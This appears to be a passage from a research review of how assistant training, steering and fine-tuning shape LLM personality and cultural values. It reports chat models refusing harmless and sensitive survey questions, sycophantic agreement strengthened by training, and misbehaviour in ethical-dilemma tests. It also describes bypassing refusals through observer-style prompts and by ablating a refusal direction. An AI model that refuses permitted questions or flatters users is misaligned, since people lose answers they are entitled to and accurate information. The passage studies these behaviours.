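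Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem on their own. However, the change they tested was to stop the Think model from writing out its reasoning before it answered, which left the answers just as similar. They didn't test asking for several answers at once. That remedy is also awkward for ordinary users, because someone who wants a witty meal plan for the week doesn't want five plans with a percentage next to each.

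Training can also go far enough that prompts stop working. Dierking and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The questions were everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers. The models soon chose the favoured side almost every time, even on subjects absent from the training. With more training, they kept choosing it even when explicitly told to answer from the other side. Some could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its answer from a list, but this ability later declined too.

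The researchers then gave the most affected Llama models a little extra training in recognising which answer expressed which value. The models' ability to follow instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90%, and they mostly kept their new default. So little training is unlikely to have taught the values from scratch, which suggests that the models had lost access to knowledge they still contained. However, the recognition questions closely resembled the test instructions, so some of the recovery may have come from practice with the wording.

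To a user, this kind of failure would look exactly like a training-data limit, but more text about collectivist societies wouldn't fix it. Commercial models are unlikely to be so badly affected, because companies train them on many goals at once, and in the persona experiments they still followed instructions to take on a broad character type.

### Whose opinions the chat model keeps

Early research found that assistant training affects the opinions models express. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with those of demographic groups in the United States. In Ziaei's summary, models trained on human feedback leaned to the left of those groups and reflected some people poorly, including those aged 65 and over. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a later study by Rozado, who gave models political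 orientation tests. Most chat models scored left of centre, while their base versions scored fairly neutral. The neutral scores are weak evidence of balanced views, because a base model that misread many of the questions would also score near the centre.

Assistant training does not always produce the same values. In a newer paper, *Whose Norms?*, it made Llama much more willing to let personal preference override a custom, and Qwen slightly more willing, but it made Mistral and DeepSeek models stricter about custom. The paper suggests that training for respect and appropriateness favours norms, while training for helpfulness favours what the individual wants.

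Assistant training can also strengthen tendencies that a base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* identified components in Llama 3.1 8B that carry a stated opinion into the answer. The ten strongest had more than twice as much effect in the chat version as in the base version, while the components that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. The tendency to agree with the user therefore seems to begin in pretraining and grow stronger with assistant training.

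### Refusals on sensitive questions

Safety training could hide cultural knowledge in a more obvious way, by teaching a model not to answer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) call this the "alignment veto" in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They tested 26 models on 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, and compared the models' answers with those of people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries.

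They classed 47 questions as harmless, such as how important family is, and 29 as sensitive, on subjects like homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality. The other 788 were in between. Their score for each answer is

$$1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the average answer in the country, and the denominator is the length of the scale. If people average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, it scores $1 - 1.4/3 \approx 0.53$.

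The researchers asked each question in three ways. In the neutral version they mentioned no country, in the persona version they began with "Imagine you are" and a nationality, and in the observer version they asked how an average person of that nationality would respond. They asked each version in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish.

Switching to the local language lowered the score by 0.050 on average, or 0.15 points on a four-point scale. Nearly every model did worse, including those built for Arabic. In Arabic, models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Zahraei and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop comes from the models' weaker command of the languages and how much from weaker cultural understanding.

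Chat models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. The gap was largest for ALLaM, an Arabic-focused model, at 37.6 percentage points, and almost zero for GPT-5. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% after training on example answers to 19% after preference training and 36% in the final model. Its score on the questions it answered also rose, from 0.60 to 0.67.

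The observer version reduced refusals of sensitive questions and improved accuracy 2.6 times as much as the persona version did. Base models, which rarely refuse, gained almost nothing from it. This is consistent with the idea that asking about other people avoids a learned refusal. Some of the improvement found earlier when models predict someone else's answer may therefore also come from avoiding refusals. With the observer version, however, answers moved closer to each country's average but represented the range of its opinions less well.

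When a model refused to answer, the researchers estimated what it would have said from the probabilities it assigned to the permitted answers as it began to refuse. On sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers models gave openly. The hidden answers were better in 19 of 23 models.

The refused and answered questions differed, which weakens this comparison. Models refused most often on homosexuality, though they were fairly accurate when they did answer. They readily answered questions on gender equality, but did so poorly. The hidden answers may have scored higher because the refused questions were easier. The difference is also small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and it disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

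The experiments on the models' internal activations are better evidence that refusal is separate from knowledge. Strengthening or weakening one pattern of activity could move the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, and with the pattern removed, the model gave the answer its probabilities had indicated. Another test used pairs of questions that differed only in the country named, where the model answered one and refused the other. Copying activations from the answered question into the refused one reversed the model's decision in 42 of 48 cases, while copying in the other direction reversed it in 7 of 48. This test covered only eight questions and one model.

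The study's design supports a narrower claim than its title makes. Assistant training teaches many models to withhold answers on a few subjects, and some of those answers would have been reasonable. Safety training is a likely cause, but the preference data at that stage also covers other goals, and the study doesn't separate them. The researchers classified only 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as cases of suppression. On another nine, mostly about gender equality, the models answered freely but incorrectly, which a change of prompt probably wouldn't fix.

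Refusals can't explain much of the dissatisfaction in Prolific's pilot either, because few people planning a city break or choosing a gadget would have received one.

### Characters that developers train on purpose

Developers also use assistant training to deliberately give a model a character. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes work to "develop and implement the ideal persona" for Claude. Anthropic has also published a constitution explaining how it wants Claude to act and why.

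OpenAI describes its aims in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

None of these five values is a temperament, and an assistant could follow them all while being dry, chatty or blunt. The document's foundation is faithfulness to what the user wants, so it seems to favour an assistant that adapts its manner to the user over one with a strong manner of its own. If so, OpenAI might not see a low rating for a "distinct and recognizable" personality as a failure. The update came out well after the pilot, though, so it can't explain those ratings.

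Training a model may not give it the character its developers want. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared ways of improving how older Claude models behaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on dilemmas similar to the test reduced bad behaviour on the test, but not on separate audits in other situations. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved behaviour more widely, even though this material looked very different from the tests.

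Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This may help explain why an assistant can seem to have a character in one conversation and none in the next. A company might train a model to be curious and candid using conversations about ethics, science and the model itself. The model could then be engaging when someone asks what it thinks about free will, yet write the same weekly meal plan as any other assistant. In that case, the model would be bland in everyday tasks because its training didn't carry over to them, and a task that called for more personality would bring it out only if the task resembled the training conversations.

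Anthropic's experiments measured whether models behaved well, not whether users found them distinctive. To test distinctiveness directly, researchers could train the same base model with and without a deliberate character, then ask people to rate both versions on ordinary tasks that the character training didn't cover.

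## Steering and retraining models on personality and culture

Researchers can also test the explanations by changing the model itself. If a very small internal change makes a bland assistant witty, the assistant must already have been capable of wit, because so small a change can't hold the knowledge that wit requires. If only training on new text makes a difference, the model probably lacked the material. This evidence is more direct than evidence from prompting, but it can mislead, since a small change may bring out a caricature and a little training may only teach the model how people answer one particular survey.

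### How steering works

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. To find a direction for sarcasm, researchers run the model on sarcastic and sincere texts, average the hidden states for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector $v$. While the model writes, they add a multiple of it to the hidden state $h$:

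$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands and averaged (3, 0) for sarcastic text and (1, 2) for sincere text. Then $v$ is (2, −2). With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hidden state of (1, 1), which is closer to the sincere average, becomes (2, 0), which is closer to the sarcastic one. The effect ends when the researchers stop adding the vector.

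### Moving models across the cultural map

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three small models along the two axes of the cultural map. They avoided direct survey questions, partly because models sometimes refuse to answer them. Llama refused 10% of these questions when told to answer as a person from a given country, and 30% when the prompt described that person's views.

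Instead, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the survey's subjects into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice between supporting (A) and opposing (B) a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers didn't wait for a written answer. They read the raw scores, $z$, that the model gave to the letters A and B, and converted them to a probability:

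$$P = \frac{e^{z_{\text{secular}}}}{e^{z_{\text{secular}}} + e^{z_{\text{traditional}}}}$$

If the secular option scores 2.0 and the traditional one 0.6, the model has an 80% chance of choosing the secular option. This method gives an answer even when the model would have refused, and it detects small changes in preference.

To check the dilemmas, the researchers gave 65 Vietnamese people the survey questions and a sample of the dilemmas. People's survey answers correlated significantly with their choices on six of the ten subjects, but the correlation was negative for one of the six, trust in others. Some dilemmas therefore measure something different from the survey question behind them.

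The researchers derived the vectors from half of the dilemmas. For each dilemma, they compared the model's hidden states when the same situation was followed by each of the two options. The table shows the average distance from the real positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the map, calculated from the study's results.

| Model | Default | Country named | Country's survey answers in prompt | Same prompt plus steering |
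|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The steering vectors contained nothing about any country. The information about India came from the prompt, which described a man called Aarav who held roughly the average Indian view on each subject, and from the choice of steering strength $\alpha$. For each country, the researchers tried a range of strengths on separate dilemmas and kept the one that brought the model closest to that country's position. The results therefore don't show that Qwen already knew how Indians differ from Danes and that steering elicited this knowledge.

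The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that Qwen had learned the difference between traditional and secular choices, but that a description of someone's opinions wasn't enough to make it choose as that person would. The description alone closed about a third of the distance to India and less than a tenth of the distance to Denmark, Mexico or Vietnam. Adding the vector closed most of the distance to all four.

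The vectors also sometimes moved models in the wrong direction. A small step meant to move models towards self-expression moved Llama slightly towards survival values in all three settings. It moved Qwen towards self-expression in dilemmas about work but towards survival in dilemmas about the law. Steering may have partly just disturbed the models' choices. That would pull the probabilities towards 50% and the models towards the middle of the map, which is closer to many countries than their default position. But Qwen also moved close to Denmark, which is far from the middle, so disturbance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Adding a random vector of the same size would have shown how much disturbance contributed, but Dang and colleagues compared steering only with prompts.

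Steering also couldn't change one kind of value without changing the other. For every unit that a vector moved a model along the intended axis, the model moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. The two axes are also correlated among real countries (0.47), so the models may have learned this pattern from the world. But the link makes it hard to portray a country like Russia, where people are fairly secular but lean towards survival values.

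Accuracy fell modestly on 1,000 general knowledge questions. Gemma's score dropped from 60.8% to 53.6% with the detailed prompt and steering, although the prompt alone had already reduced it to 56.2%. Qwen's score dropped by 3.4 points and Llama's by 1.

### A vector that works across languages

Veselovsky and colleagues found better evidence of hidden cultural knowledge by steering Gemma 2 9B. They built each steering vector from two versions of the same questions, without the answers. For example, one version was in English and the other in Russian, or one named the user's country and the other didn't. Vectors built from questions about people's names also improved answers about cities, and they worked in languages other than the one they came from.

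The researchers also found preliminary evidence for a single vector that moves answers towards the culture associated with the prompt's language. Since one vector can't contain a list of Turkish names for Turkish prompts and Bengali names for Bengali prompts, the names must come from the model's weights, and the vector makes the model more likely to use them. This is strong evidence of an elicitation gap, at least for common names and large cities.

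Steering also avoided some side effects of naming the country. Steered answers were as varied as those the model gave when no country was named, and less stereotypical than those it gave when one was. Another language model judged how stereotypical the answers were, so it would be useful to know whether people from those countries agree.

Other attempts show that steering is far from a complete solution. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in the BLEnD competition, tried to draw out cultural knowledge by steering models towards a language, and reports that this has clear limits when used alone. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tested one vector per country as a baseline, and suggests that a single fixed direction is a poor match for a target with six attributes.

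*YaPO* (2026) reports better results with steering vectors learned from examples, tested in fifteen cultural contexts that include countries sharing a language. Learning a vector this way is partway between steering a model and training it, so the results are harder to interpret because the vector may contain information the model lacked.

### Directions for personality traits

Researchers find directions for the Big Five in much the same way, by contrasting prompts for high and low levels of each trait. They can also use these directions to measure personality without a questionnaire. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by calculating how far a model's hidden states lie along each direction.

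Studies disagree about whether steering changes personality better than a prompt does. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier work often used the wrong steering strengths. The same strength $\alpha$ can be overwhelming in one layer and negligible in another. They therefore measured strength relative to the distance between the two groups of hidden states, and increased it until the model no longer wrote fluently.

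The researchers tested 14 models with open questions, such as what the model would do if it saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. In 11 of the models, steering brought out the intended traits better than a strong personality prompt did, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the two worked best in 13. However, the classifier that scored the answers had learned from the same 1,000 statements that the researchers used to find the steering vectors, so steered answers could have scored well partly because they resembled those statements.

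*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports less promising results for steering. Directions detected traits well, but steering with them depended heavily on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt overrode it. Both sets of results could be right, since a vector may strengthen a prompt for the same trait but be overridden by a prompt for the opposite one.

Steering can easily produce a caricature. When Blas and colleagues steered a Llama model towards sadism partway through an essay on *Finding Nemo*, it described Marlin, the film's anxious father, as "a master of manipulation and control" who enjoys his son's suffering. The writing was fluent, but steering had changed the plot as well as the tone. Steering one trait also changed others, but not in the patterns found in people, where extraversion and openness, for example, tend to go together. A model steered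 towards extraversion may therefore be unlike most real extraverts in other ways.

Even so, these experiments are evidence against the idea that models are bland because they never learned anything else. A model can have a direction for extraversion only if it represents the difference between outgoing and reserved writing. The experiments didn't include user feedback, so it is less clear whether people would enjoy talking to a steered model during a longer task, such as planning a week of meals.

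### PsychAdapter

*PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) permanently adds parameters to a model that feed a list of trait scores into every layer. For the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, this took 55,296 new parameters, less than 0.01% of the total. The scores cover the Big Five personality traits, and other versions cover depression, life satisfaction and age. A setting of (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) represents someone three standard deviations above average in extraversion and average in the other four traits.

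Two psychologists reached the 87% accuracy mentioned earlier by sorting groups of five short texts into low, neutral and high levels of a trait, without knowing the settings used to generate them. Guessing would have given 33%. But the low and high settings were three standard deviations from average, which made the traits obvious in the texts. Only about one person in 740 is as extraverted as the high setting. Texts generated at that setting are about parties and getting drunk with friends, and those at the lowest agreeableness setting consist mostly of swearing.

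The researchers also tested finer differences by adding levels at 1.5 standard deviations, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. For Gemma, the judge picked the correct level from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is good, but less precise than a setting like "+1.7" suggests.

PsychAdapter seems to do more than bring out what a model already knows, despite the small size of the addition. The training on labelled posts also adjusted the model itself, and Stanford HAI stresses that the trait patterns come from people's writing, not from a model's guess at how an extravert sounds. GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, also reached 74% on the five-level test, while the much more capable Llama 3 8B reached 68%. If PsychAdapter mainly drew on what models had learned in pretraining, we would expect Llama to do better.

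The outputs are also short posts, not help with a task. A user who set an assistant to high extraversion wouldn't want it to bring up last night's party while helping plan a trip to Prague.

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey data is quick, but it is hard to tell what the model learns. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* trained Bielik, a Polish model, and Qwen3 4B on the most common answers of particular groups in the World Values Survey. Bielik's training data was 1,180 answers from five groups of Americans, such as men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and Qwen's was 1,003 answers from five Chinese groups. Training took less than 15 minutes.

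The researchers left out every question about religion, then tested the models on how important God is in people's lives, on a scale from 1 to 10, so any improvement would have to come from something more general than memorising the answer. The table shows the average change in the distance between the models' answers and people's. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model and training data | Groups in the training data | Other Americans | Slovaks | Other Chinese groups |
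|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, American answers | −17% | +6% | −10% | +50% |
| Qwen, Chinese answers | +14% | −14% | +2% | +28% |

Bielik seems to have learned to give higher numbers to everyone. The researchers interpret its improvement as cultural learning that carried over to a new subject, but the other columns make this doubtful. The model's answers for Slovaks improved even though they weren't in the training data, while its answers for other Americans got slightly worse on average. Giving higher numbers made its answers more accurate for fairly religious groups and less accurate for the Chinese, 52% of whom answer 1. The five groups that Bielik portrayed worst were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

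After training on the answers of a very secular population, Qwen rated God as even more important to that population than it had before. The researchers suspect that the model's small size and earlier assistant training interfered, but they tested neither explanation.

ACE-Align is a more careful attempt. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, used the answers of about 22,000 people in 14 countries to teach models how answers change with gender, education, marital status and living in a town or the countryside. For each answer $y$, the model learns to match the difference

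$$p(y \mid A=1, Z) - p(y \mid A=0, Z)$$

where $A$ is the characteristic that changes and $Z$ is everything that stays the same, including the country and the question. Suppose 40% of married, college-educated women in rural Germany agree with a statement, compared with 55% of otherwise similar women without a degree. The model's probability of agreeing should then also rise by 15 points when the prompt removes the degree. A separate step trains the model on each group's most common answer.

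For 11 of the countries, the test questions came from a different survey, the International Social Survey Programme. The three African countries weren't in that survey, so Luo and colleagues tested them on held-out World Values Survey data. A score of 100 means the model's answers have the same distribution as people's. The next table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt contained a country and one other characteristic.

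| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 81.3 |
| Most common answers only | 80.3 |
| Differences between groups only | 82.7 |
| SimLLM, an earlier method for simulating survey answers | 84.5 |
| ACE-Align | 85.9 |

On a five-point scale, ACE-Align reduced the average distance from people's answers from 0.75 points to 0.57. Training only on the most common answers made the score slightly worse, possibly in part because the score penalises answers that are too alike, and training on a single answer per question encourages such answers. SimLLM achieved about 70% of ACE-Align's gain, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on matching the effects of each characteristic.

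For the 11 countries with both kinds of test, the model's score rose by 8.7 points on held-out data from the survey used for training, but by only 3.7 points on the other survey. More than half of the gain therefore didn't carry over to questions from a different source, although the rest is evidence that the model learned something beyond one questionnaire.

The gains on the new survey were largest for the Philippines (6.5 points) and India (6.2), and smallest for New Zealand (1.7). All 14 countries were in the training data, so these results don't show whether the method would help with a country outside that data. Luo and colleagues did withhold some combinations of characteristics from training, and the model did about as well on those as on the combinations it had seen.

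### Models built for a region

If missing text is the problem, a model trained on more text from a region should understand its people better. Comparing existing models is a poor way to find out. Before any fine-tuning, the distances in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* looked like this, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
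| Gemma 3 12B (US) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

None of the three models did best on its own country, and Qwen did worst on China. Poland wasn't in that round of the survey, so Slovaks stood in for Poles, and Bielik was closer to them than to Americans. But the models differ in size, design and assistant training as well as in the text they were trained on, and the test was a single question about God.

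A proper comparison would continue pretraining one copy of a model on regional text and another on the same amount of other text, then give both the same assistant training. Waight and colleagues used this design in their experiment with Chinese state media. It could also test whether a million pages of Gujarati writing improve a model's knowledge of everyday life in Gujarat.

Such an experiment would also need to separate the effect of the text's language from the effect of its content. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites a study by Jinnai in which a model fine-tuned on Japanese moral norms in English did better than one fine-tuned on Western norms in Japanese. Adding a lot of text in a local language may therefore do little to improve a model's cultural understanding if most of that text is translated American journalism.

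### Telling old knowledge from new

A successful intervention can have several causes, and each needs its own comparison:

| Possible explanation | Comparison that tests it | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| The vector supplied the answers | Use a vector from one language or task on another | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| The model learned one survey's answers | Test it on a different survey | Luo and colleagues |
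| The model only uses the scale differently | Test groups outside the training data | *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* |
| Any change to the prompt affects the answers | Change an irrelevant detail | Luo and colleagues |
| Any extra text would have the same effect | Train on the same amount of other text | Waight and colleagues |

As the irrelevant detail, Luo and colleagues changed a respondent's ID or the first letter of their name. Changing the person's education affected the original model's answers six to eight times as much. The model therefore already treated education as meaningful before training, though its answers did not necessarily change in the right way.

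Another useful comparison would be to train a model on real survey answers with the country labels swapped, so that Mexico's answers are labelled as India's. If the model's score for India improved almost as much as with the correct labels, it would mostly have learned how people in general answer surveys. To detect caricature, researchers could ask people from a country to distinguish a steered model's answers from ones their neighbours wrote.

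Failed interventions are harder to interpret. Steering may fail because the researchers chose the wrong layer, or because the model doesn't represent the quality as a single direction. Fine-tuning may fail because the model is too small, as may have happened with Qwen.

The amount of training a model needs could also help show whether it already knew something. Dierking and colleagues needed very little training to restore their models' ability to follow both sides of a value disagreement, and they knew the models had previously had that ability. For a rare custom, nobody knows what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers could invent a wedding custom, count how many examples a model needs before it uses the custom correctly in a toast, and do the same with a real one from rural Bangladesh. If the model learned the real custom after five examples and the invented one after fifty, it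 had probably come across the real one before.
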